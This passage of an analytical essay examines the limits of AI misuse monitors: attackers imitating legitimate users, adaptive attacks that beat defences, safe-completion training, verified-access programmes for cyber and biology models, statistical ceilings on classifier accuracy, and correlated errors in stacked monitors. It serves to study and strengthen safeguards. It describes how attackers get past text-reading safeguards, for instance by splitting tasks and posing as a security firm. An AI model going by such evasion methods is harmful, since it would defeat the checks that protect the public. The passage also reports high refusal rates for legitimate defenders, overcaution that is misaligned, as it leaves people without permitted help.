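The proofs are short and seem correct, so their relevance depends on how closely the assumptions match real use. The assumption that the same answer serves both uses is plausible for much security work. Even a repaired copy of the shop's code helps an intruder who has the old version, since comparing the two reveals the flaw. The paper also cites tests built from professional tasks that a model can complete correctly only by producing something harmful. But checking the assumption for a particular task would require rating every available answer for both kinds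 of user, and the paper includes no such ratings.

There is better evidence that attackers can imitate legitimate users. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers split their work into smaller tasks and falsely claimed to represent a legitimate security organisation. The paper also cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues (2025), in which attackers who studied a defence and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve recent defences. Even on tests meant to tell people from programs, automated solvers pass about as often as people do.

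These results show that skilled attackers get past safeguards that read text, but not necessarily by copying legitimate users. An attack may succeed through odd wording that no legitimate user would choose, and a better monitor could then catch it. Karne's retraining experiment showed that some failures that look like successful disguise are avoidable errors. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* accepts that a claim about a deployed system needs an estimate of δ for that system, but gives none.

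The theorem also concerns the worst case, in which an attacker imitates legitimate users perfectly, and many attackers can't do that. Suppose 80% of attackers are recognizable, and the monitor refuses all of them without refusing any legitimate user. The other 20% imitate legitimate users perfectly and receive the root-cause analysis. Average attacker help is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is below the limit of 0.1 without any credential, although the worst case is still 0.4.

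Which of these numbers matters depends on the harm. A company that stops four in five would-be fraudsters has probably prevented most of the fraud. With a biological weapon, a single capable attacker might be enough, and capable attackers are also the most likely to imitate a lawful user well. The theorem is therefore a strong argument about rare and catastrophic misuse, but a much weaker one about everyday abuse.

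The assumption about timing holds for text that a user takes away. It is weaker when the model acts for the user, because part of the use happens while the monitor is running. If the intruder asks an AI agent to attack the shop's live website, the site's address appears in the agent's commands, and a monitor could compare it with a list of systems the user has permission to test. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advises security teams to specify which systems and actions are authorised, and describes a feature that reviews certain actions before an agent carries them out. But an intruder can put the shop's website on his own list, so the list helps against him only if someone checks who owns the site.

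### Partial answers

A company can lower Γ(q) without learning anything about its users by finding better answers to offer. If it could only refuse or give a full exploit, Γ(0.7) would be 0.665. The two partial answers reduce it to 0.4. Adding an answer worth 0.7 to the tester but only 0.2 to an intruder would halve that.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to give partial answers of this kind. OpenAI had previously trained its models to comply or refuse based on a request's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. Its o3 model gave detailed figures for igniting a fireworks material from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same figures began with "Tell me how to light" the material.

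Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. Examples first teach the model to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In a second stage, the model earns a reward for each answer,

r = h × s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing, while general guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The policy asks whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so s is a rough stand-in for low attacker value. The training doesn't ignore intent altogether, because the policy still calls for a refusal when a user plainly states a wish to do harm.

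Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each, graded by a language model. On dual-use requests, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers than the version trained to refuse, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. On openly malicious requests, the two versions were similarly safe overall, though the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on requests about illicit activity. It scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a four-point scale, mostly because it gave warnings and alternatives instead of flat refusals.

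Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%. The rest were ties.

A separate test used 620 requests related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, with o3. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much besides safety training, so this gap cannot be attributed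 to the new training alone.

These results are encouraging for partial answers, but they don't measure Γ. A grader may judge helpfulness differently from a security tester, especially one who needs the details that the model left out. The helpfulness scores also cover only answers that the grader rated safe, so the two versions' averages come from different sets of answers. Nobody measured how much the partial answers would help a real attacker.

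OpenAI still uses partial answers. Its *GPT-5.6* system card, which covers three models that the company rates as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity, mentions safe completions that did not fully answer some biology test questions. But the tester and the intruder get the same partial answer, and sometimes the tester needs the full exploit. With a target of 1, the partial answers in the example menu don't help, and Γ(1) stays at 0.95.

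### Verified access to cyber models

To give the tester the exploit without giving it to everyone, a company has to verify something about her that an intruder can't fake. Demand for such access is considerable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and the company later added further levels for people who could show that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red is for approved organisations. OpenAI lists what each tier unlocks, including these models:

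| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Completion rates can differ greatly between tiers. OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI says Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses some requests. This is probably why Blue made so little difference on this test.

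To be approved, individual applicants go through a government ID check and the kind of customer identity checks that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key whose secret code nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI does not accept a code stored on a phone or in a password manager. Approved users must limit their work to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

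The hardware key makes remote account theft harder, and the ID check makes it harder to use a made-up identity, but neither shows what the person will do with an exploit. A tester who has passed every check can still sell one, and in the theorem such misuse counts against the credential just as theft does. Unless someone verifies compliance with the permission rule, it relies on the tester's promise.

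The checks can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI reports that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or explain the fault. Some legitimate users can't get a credential at all because Daybreak is unavailable in their region. Others have a credential but are still blocked, for instance when a safeguard treats their request as too ambiguous.

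### Verified access to biology models

For biology, OpenAI approves organisations and asks them to control their own staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. Under the terms, the organisation declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insiders, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. The organisation must also name someone to oversee access and tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

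These conditions address the risk of an approved user turning malicious more directly than an ID check does, but they also exclude scientists who work outside a qualifying institution. OpenAI restricts its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, even further. At launch, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Rosalind* describes expanded access for eligible organisations.

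### Missing error rates

The results of such a programme depend on what share of legitimate users and what share of attackers are verified. In a simple version, suppose unverified users get mitigation advice and verified users get the full exploit. If half of all legitimate users are verified, their average value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, the same target as before. If 1% of attackers have a verified account, average attacker help is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.11, far below the 0.4 that the company would have to accept without credentials. If 10% of attackers have one, the average is about 0.19. In both cases, each attacker with a verified account still receives 0.95.

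The calculation needs the share of legitimate users who are verified and the share of attackers who are verified. OpenAI's August announcement, its overview of the Daybreak tiers and its biology application form give neither share. The 95.0% and 2.0% figures measure how often a model answers once a user has access, not whether the right people have access. OpenAI has also given an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* describes their tests as covering the model's capabilities and safeguards, not the vetting of users.

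The attackers' share would be hard to measure even for a company that wanted to publish it, since people who deceive the vetting have reason to hide it. OpenAI could submit test applications under false identities and count the approvals, but that would miss stolen accounts and approved users who later turn to crime. The 24-hour reports from biology customers could give only a minimum count of misuse, because organisations can report only what they notice.

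## Estimating the limit on real data

Researchers can calculate the Bayes error directly if they know η, the probability that a case is harmful, for each case in a large sample. They know η in artificial tests, where a program sets it, but not in real traffic. There, they can estimate the Bayes error from the votes of several people who label the same case, or from the labels of similar cases.

### Votes in place of probabilities

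A *soft label* is a probability that a case is harmful, where an ordinary label is just "harmful" or "harmless". Ushio and colleagues extend a method that Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2023, which can use raters' votes as soft labels. If c is the share of raters who call a case harmful, then

estimated Bayes error = average of min(c, 1 − c).

Suppose five raters vote 5–0 on one case, 4–1 on another and 3–2 on a third. The minority shares are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and their average gives an estimate of 20%. The calculation uses only the vote counts, so a company could let outsiders check it without showing them any user's conversation.

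If c were exactly η, 10,000 cases would be enough to get within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with 95% confidence. But a handful of votes is a rough guide to η. Take a case with an η of 0.5 and let five raters vote independently:

| Vote | Probability | Minority share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5–0 either way | 2/32 | 0 |
| 4–1 either way | 10/32 | 0.2 |
| 3–2 either way | 20/32 | 0.4 |

With five raters, the minority share averages 0.31, although the correct value is 0.5. Five votes cannot split evenly, and the formula always counts whichever side happens to get fewer votes. With one rater the share is always 0, however hard the case, and it would average 0.25 with three raters and 0.44 with fifty.

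Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate is, on average, no higher than the Bayes error, so using too few raters makes the ceiling on accuracy look too high. In the 1,000-output example, suppose raters voted on each of the 400 flaw analyses as if tossing a coin. Five raters per output would give an estimated Bayes error of 12.5% instead of 20%, and a ceiling of 87.5% instead of 80%.

The bias is much smaller for clearer cases. When η is 0.1, the estimate from five raters averages 0.098. The overall bias therefore depends on how many cases are close to 50–50, and Ushio and colleagues use the error rate of a good classifier to put an upper bound on that number. They applied this method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, sorted into animals and everything else, with about fifty votes per image. The bias was at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 under the earlier bound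 from Ishida and colleagues.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new case the label of the most similar case in a labelled collection. As the collection grows, the two cases come to have practically the same η. Their labels are then like two independent draws with the same η, and the rule makes an error when they differ, with probability 2η(1 − η).

Let r be the smaller of η and 1 − η. Since 1 − r is at least ½, 2r(1 − r) is at least r, so the neighbour error is at least the Bayes error. There is also an upper limit, because the curve 2r(1 − r) bends downwards and its average cannot exceed its value at the average r. Writing R for the Bayes error and N for the neighbour error with unlimited data,

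R ≤ N ≤ 2R(1 − R).

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published this inequality in 1967. If N is 18%, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. The lower bound is 10% because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The range applies only to the representation used to measure similarity. Suppose a program reduces each text to its topic. A phishing email and a lesson on spotting phishing would be close neighbours, and the rule would often confuse them, although any reader could tell them apart. By the data-processing inequality, the Bayes error for the full text cannot be higher than for the reduced version, but it may be lower. The upper end of the range, 18%, therefore still holds for the full text, but the lower end does not.

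The lower end also depends on having enough data. In a small collection the nearest neighbour may not be very near, so the measured error is usually above N. Using the measured error in the inequality therefore tends to overestimate the lowest possible error, even for the chosen representation.

The same algebra works if the average disagreement between pairs of raters replaces N, because two people who vote independently on a case disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). This avoids the bias from small panels, since even two raters per case give a correct disagreement rate on average.

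In Saebo and colleagues' study, for example, pairs drawn from three security experts disagreed 17.6% of the time about whether a proof of concept was safe or risky. If the experts voted independently and represent a larger pool, the lowest possible error in predicting another expert's verdict is between 9.8% and 17.6%. Using the average minority share among the three experts as the estimate would give 8.8%, which is below that range.

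### Ambiguity, carelessness and vague policy

These estimates treat every disagreement as evidence that a case is ambiguous, but experts can also disagree because one of them made a mistake. The 17.6% disagreement rate could mean that 35% of the requests were toss-ups and the rest were clear, in which case the Bayes error is 17.6%. It could also mean that every request had a clear answer and each expert got 9.8% of them wrong. A monitor could then, in principle, make no errors.

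The experts may also have read the scoring rules differently. In that case, more precise rules would remove the disagreement without any new evidence about the requests. Asking the same expert twice could help separate these causes, because an expert is unlikely to repeat a slip but will probably read the rules the same way again.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) examined how much such estimates depend on the method. The main data were short texts, each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people. With seven emotion classes, the estimated minimum error was 25.8% from the raw votes and 39.1% after a standard correction for the small number of labellers per text. A representative classifier had an error of 38.8%, which is well above the first estimate and slightly below the second.

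Part of the analysis uses *Fano's inequality*, which turns the unpredictability of a label into a minimum error. If a case has K possible labels and its votes have an entropy of H bits, the error e must satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With only two labels, the last term is zero and the inequality reduces to e ≥ min(η, 1 − η). For a decision between "harmful" and "harmless", Fano's inequality therefore gives the same limit as the soft-label formula, with the same difficulty in estimating η.

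Inoshita also tried to remove careless votes. The method assumes that each annotator answers at random at some fixed rate, and it estimates those rates from the many texts labeled by more than one annotator. Across the corrections, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimate is flawed. The only claim that passed every check was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

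The estimates were similarly uncertain on a task closer to harm detection, judging whether a text is offensive. An existing classifier had an error of 33.2%. The most cautious method estimated that 41% of that error was unavoidable, while two others put the share at 62% to 64%. Inoshita acknowledges that, with so few annotators, the correction for noise cannot be fully separated from the correction for small panels. An annotator who consistently reads the rules in an unusual way could also look careless under this model.

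A vague policy is harder to identify when a study has no votes. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that sort requests into seven kinds of harm. On "harmful advice", every model had an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of about 0.20 and found only about 14% of the requests in that category. They conclude that the category's definition is to blame, because networks with 4 million parameters and a guard model with 8 billion had similarly low scores.

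The definition seems poor. It covers harm that takes the form of advice, so advice on committing fraud could count as either harmful advice or an illicit act, but the benchmark gives each request only one label. The uniform failure is weaker evidence of a poor definition than it seems, because the smaller models were trained on labels from the 8-billion-parameter guard and would tend to repeat its mistakes. The guard's categories also cover only specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, and the smaller models were apparently never trained on the wider definition. To test whether the definition caused the failure, several people would have to label the same requests under the old definition and a clearer one.

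### Soft labels from models

A language model can supply a probability for every case with almost no effort, but using these scores in place of votes is risky because they may have little relation to η.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models and four specialised guards on seven public benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The items included requests, requests with a model's answer, statements, and descriptions of actions. The models classified each item as one to flag or not, and Hu recorded their confidence in the verdict.

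The general-purpose models were on average 94% confident but right only 74% of the time. Using their scores as soft labels would give an estimated Bayes error of 6%, the average probability they gave to the other verdict. This number would mostly reflect their overconfidence. Hu reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 using temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by a single fitted constant and doesn't change any verdicts.

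Better calibration still doesn't give the accuracy limit. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the cases that receive a score of 0.3 are harmful. Ushio and colleagues give a counterexample in which half of all cases are harmful and a perfect monitor could classify every case correctly. A model that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the formula would give a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is 0. In general, the average of min(c, 1 − c) for a calibrated score is the model's own error rate with a threshold of 0.5.

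Ushio and colleagues propose *isotonic calibration*, which needs one true label per case. It sorts the cases by score and replaces the scores with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the labels. If four cases, from lowest to highest score, are harmless, harmful, harmless and harmful, their new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 25%.

The estimate provably approaches the Bayes error as the number of cases grows, provided the original scores rank cases correctly by η. This may be a reasonable assumption for averaged human ratings. For a monitor's scores, it presupposes most of what we want to find out, because a monitor that ranks every case correctly needs only the right threshold to reach the highest possible accuracy. If the monitor ranks cases badly, the method will count some of the monitor's avoidable error as unavoidable.

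Raters must also see the same evidence as the monitor. For a second set of CIFAR-10 labels, people judged shrunken photographs, while the original labels correspond more closely to the full-size versions. The Bayes error estimated from the second set exceeded an existing classifier's 0.05% error rate, which would be possible for the true Bayes error only through sampling error. Similarly, raters who see only a model's answer may disagree about cases that a monitor could classify correctly from the whole exchange.

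Automated judges can also give uncertain scores for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) studied judges that score an answer 0 for harmful, 1 for safe and 0.5 for ambiguous. When a small model replies to a dangerous request with gibberish, 0.5 is the correct score, because the reply is neither harmful nor a refusal. If that score were used as a soft label, the reply would count as a case that even the best monitor gets wrong half the time, although nobody could misuse gibberish. Across 26 small models, ambiguous verdicts were more common for complex requests and less fluent answers.

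Even close agreement between models can be misleading. Hu asked two newer language models to relabel 150 of the items. On 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, the two models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but their kappas with the benchmark's own labels were only 0.68 and 0.61. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models judged harm by a similar standard that differed from the benchmark's. Their votes would give a low estimate of the Bayes error, even though the benchmark would count many of the labels they agreed on as mistakes.

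### Agreement about a text that some users misuse

Raters can estimate the limit only for the kind of harm they were asked about. Suppose five raters read the 400 flaw analyses in the 1,000-output example under a policy that permits such analyses, and all five mark every analysis harmless. The estimated Bayes error is then 0 and the estimated accuracy ceiling is 100%, which may be right for predicting policy breaches. But intruders received half of those analyses, so the Bayes error for predicting misuse is still 20%.

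The votes estimate the probability that a rater will call the text harmful. Predicting misuse depends on a different η, the probability that a user who receives the text will do harm with it. More raters would make the first estimate more precise but would give no information about the second.

Raters could instead guess what fraction of recipients will misuse each text. But a rater who guesses 1% when the true rate is 0.1% would rarely find out, so even experts have little chance to improve.

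Records of what users later did, such as abuse reports that investigators trace back to particular exchanges, would be better evidence, but they miss any misuse that nobody discovers. Suppose investigators trace only 20 of the 200 flaw analyses that intruders used, and the company labels the other 180 harmless. Only 5% of all flaw analyses are then labeled harmful, and the estimated Bayes error is 2% instead of 20%. The estimate of the monitor's maximum accuracy therefore rises as investigators find less of the misuse.

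### Different cases, different limits

Even a perfect estimate of the limit applies only to the mix of cases it was computed from. In the 1,000-output example, 40% of harmless outputs are flaw analyses. If only 10% were, TV would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and the ceiling on balanced accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%, even though the harmful outputs and the monitor stayed the same. A test containing only flaw analyses would have a TV of 0 and a ceiling of 50%.

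The choice of harmless cases can also reverse a detector's apparent performance. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) scored requests by how a model's uncertainty about the next word, read from a middle layer, changed from word to word. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best score had an average AUROC of 0.941 when the harmless requests came from two general collections, but only 0.348 when they were designed to resemble harmful ones.

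The fall to 0.348 does not show that the two kinds of request were inseparable, because an AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless requests tended to score higher than harmful ones. Reversing the score would give 0.652. On one of the three harmful sets, the AUROC was 0.09, so reversing the score would give 0.91. The detector seems to have responded to how requests were built, which happened to correlate with harm in one comparison and with harmlessness in the other. Nikolenko and colleagues accordingly describe their score as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless requests, not as an absolute detector of malicious content.

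Results also vary with the type of violation. In tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 0.775 for physical harm and 0.384 for illicit acts on the same standard set. A model had to name the right category to score, so confusion between kinds of harm may explain part of the difference.

Safety-Flag measures how often each model wrongly flags or wrongly passes an item. The figures below are averages over the benchmarks, and balanced accuracy is calculated from the two error rates. Safety-Flag did not score the four guard models in the last rows on the benchmark of everyday moral judgments, which is outside their purpose.

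| Model | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 80% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 82% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 88% |

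Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B make opposite mistakes, and the averages don't show how much results differ between datasets. OLMo-2-7B missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a set of requests with answers, but only 16% in XSTest, a set of requests that includes harmless ones with alarming wording. Some of these differences also come from what a classifier's policy covers. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are items it was never meant to flag.

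Much of the error was avoidable. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions, which did not change the evidence about each item. On XSTest, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% while its miss rate rose from 0% to 3%, so its balanced accuracy rose from about 52% to 82%. On the moral-judgment benchmark, the same swap took OLMo-2-7B from missing 80% of the harmful items to flagging 73% of the harmless ones.

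Balanced tests like these can also favour a monitor that would be useless when harmful outputs are rare. Hu weighs misses against false alarms at several prevalences and finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the general-purpose models when 1% of items are harmful and both errors count equally. With a false alarm rate of 0.098 and a miss rate of 0.541, its expected loss is 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 0.541, or about 0.10 per item, compared with 0.01 for a monitor that never flags anything.

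### Sample sizes for rare errors

Companies that monitor millions of exchanges need far lower false-alarm rates than benchmarks of this size can measure. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 0.05%, this probability falls to 5% at about 6,000 cases, so a tester who sees no false alarms in that many harmless cases can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%.

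One false alarm raises the number of harmless cases needed to about 9,500, and two raise it to about 12,600. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 0.05% to within a fifth of its value, instead of only setting an upper limit, would take about 190,000 harmless cases.

Each benchmark in Safety-Flag has about 100 harmless items, so a classifier that flags none of them has only been shown to have a false-alarm rate below 3%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used 600 harmless requests, and their best model wrongly flagged 23 of them, or 3.8% (95% interval 2.3% to 5.3%). Even if it had flagged none, 600 requests would only be enough to show a rate below 0.5%.

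The error rate of the labels must be no higher than the false-alarm rate being measured. If 1 in 1,000 exchanges is harmful, a company that samples 6,000 from its traffic and assumes they are all harmless will mislabel about six. A monitor that flags five of those six and nothing else will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, although its true rate is zero.

Measuring the detection rate is harder still because harmful cases are scarce. A tester needs about 140 harmful cases to estimate a detection rate near 90% to within five percentage points. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 140,000 randomly chosen exchanges to find that many. Harmful requests written for a test are easier to collect, but a detection rate measured on them may not hold for the company's traffic.

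Checking a sample of unflagged exchanges gives only a rough estimate of a monitor's detection rate. The monitor described earlier catches 90 of the 100 harmful cases in 100,000 exchanges and leaves 98,911 exchanges unflagged. If reviewers read 6,000 of those, they will find no harm about half the time. They can then conclude that fewer than 0.05% of unflagged exchanges are harmful, but that still allows about 49 misses, so the detection rate could be as low as 65%.

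Small samples can also make a safety guarantee worthless. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) notes that a guardrail for AI agents can sometimes meet a guaranteed limit on missed violations only by blocking everything. Suppose a company has 50 examples of violations and sets the guardrail's threshold just low enough to catch them all. If the next violation is similar to those 50, it has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring below all of them, so the company can guarantee a miss rate of about 2% but not 1%. With this method, guaranteeing 1% requires either at least 99 examples or blocking every action.

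Comparing two monitors takes fewer cases if both judge the same ones. Ray points out that the usual formulas for independent samples are then wrong. Suppose two monitors make 100 and 118 errors on the same 1,000 cases. If we treated the results as independent samples, the difference could easily be chance. But if the monitors disagree on only 30 cases and the better one is right on 24 of those, equally accurate monitors would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 700 comparisons.

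## What a second stage of checking can and cannot add

In staged triage, a second monitor checks only the cases that the first one escalates, and the company acts when both flag a case. The overall detection rate is the first stage's detection rate times the second stage's rate on the harmful cases that reach it. False-alarm rates multiply in the same way.

Suppose the first stage flags 99% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. Of the cases it escalates, the second stage flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Then

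detection rate = 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05%,

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%.

In 100,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the first stage escalates 99 harmful and 4,995 harmless exchanges. The second stage checks those 5,094 and flags about 94 harmful and 50 harmless ones. Precision rises from 1.9% to 65%, but the system misses five more harmful exchanges.

A harmful case that the first stage lets through never reaches the second, so improving the second stage cannot catch it. This is why a highly sensitive test usually comes first and a highly specific one second, an order described in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases.

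The first stage can also act alone on clear cases and escalate only uncertain ones. If it flags 60% of harmful cases outright and escalates another 39%, of which the second stage catches 90%, overall detection is 60% + 0.39 × 90%, or about 95%.

### Why rates from all traffic do not multiply

Companies often test each monitor separately on all traffic. They can multiply the measured rates to get the combined rates only if the two monitors' verdicts are independent among harmful cases and also among harmless ones.

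If the second stage's 95% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate had been measured on all traffic, the pair would catch between 94% and 95% of harmful cases, depending on how often the two monitors agree. That difference is small, but the pair's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and at 1% precision would be about 9% instead of 65%.

Look-alike cases push the false-alarm rate towards the high end of its range, because both monitors tend to flag a harmless case that resembles harmful ones. In the example with a million outputs, 1,000 are harmful, and 400 of those are flaw analyses that look the same as 399,600 harmless ones. A monitor that flags every plainly harmful output and every flaw analysis has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Another that flags every plainly harmful output and a random quarter of the flaw analyses has rates of 70% and 10%.

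Multiplying the two monitors' rates suggests that the pair detects 70% of harmful outputs and raises false alarms on 4% of harmless ones. No monitor can achieve this, because the total variation distance between harmful and harmless outputs is 0.6, which limits detection to 64% at a 4% false-alarm rate. The pair's actual false-alarm rate is 10%, because the first monitor also flags every harmless output that the second one flags.

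Researchers have measured the same effect in medical tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, used records of 1,309 patients with bowel symptoms who took the same stool test twice. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, 9.9% tested positive the first time and 8.5% the second. If the two results were independent, 0.8% would have tested positive both times, but 4.8% did, nearly six times as many. Whatever caused a false positive on the first test was often still present at the second.

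The company could instead act when either monitor flags a case. At the rates above, this would raise the detection rate to 99.95% and the false-alarm rate to 5.95% if the monitors' verdicts are independent. The choice between the two rules depends on whether the company can better tolerate missed cases or false alarms, because requiring both flags can never raise the detection rate above that of either monitor alone, and accepting either flag can never lower the false-alarm rate below that of either monitor alone.

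Treating an output as harmful when either of two monitors flags it catches more harmful outputs only if the second monitor finds some that the first missed. Fanshawe and colleagues calculate that repeating a cancer test would raise detection from 90% to 99% if the two results were independent. In their data, detection stayed at 90% because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, while 48 more healthy patients tested positive. The data included only ten cancers, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, but the increase in false alarms is much better established.

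### A second reading of the same evidence

However many stages it has, a system that reads only one observation cannot exceed the bound d ≤ f + TV.

A second stage can still bring a weak system up to the accuracy limit. Suppose a monitor that uses little compute flags all 600 plainly harmful outputs in the million-output example, along with 19,400 harmless recipes that mention knives or bleach. A more accurate monitor then checks those 20,000 outputs and clears the recipes. The system now has no false alarms and still catches 60% of harmful outputs, the most that any system can catch without false alarms.

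Two-stage checking also uses much less compute than giving every output to the careful monitor. If a quick reading takes 1 unit of compute and a careful one takes 100, the two stages average 3 units per output, because only 2% of outputs get the careful reading.

These savings are easier to find in practice than gains in accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied graders that check essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Jev, a cheap classifier that returns only probabilities, graded everything, and a language model regraded the cases on which Jev was least confident. The design is the same as in two-stage harm detection, though the task is different. On seven of nine test sets, such a system could match the best language model for less than half its cost. It was at most 2 percentage points more accurate than the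 best single grader, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

The graders made the same mistakes as Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with three language models' grades for the same items. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. A system that escalates only uncertain cases would leave these errors in place, and escalating them to these models would have corrected hardly any.

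Some of the "errors" may be disputable, since most were on items where the human raters had disagreed. Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier of the same kind, gave a similar result (86.5% against 47.9%), except that the language models repeated its errors on learners' essays no more often than expected by chance.

Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges, and estimate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges,

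effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

gives the same figure when the correlation ρ is 0.21. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel, whose majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker, redundant ones.

A second monitor from another developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Some of this similarity is unavoidable for harm monitors, because two monitors that are as accurate as possible will err only on the look-alike cases.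 Their errors will therefore coincide even if the monitors have nothing else in common.

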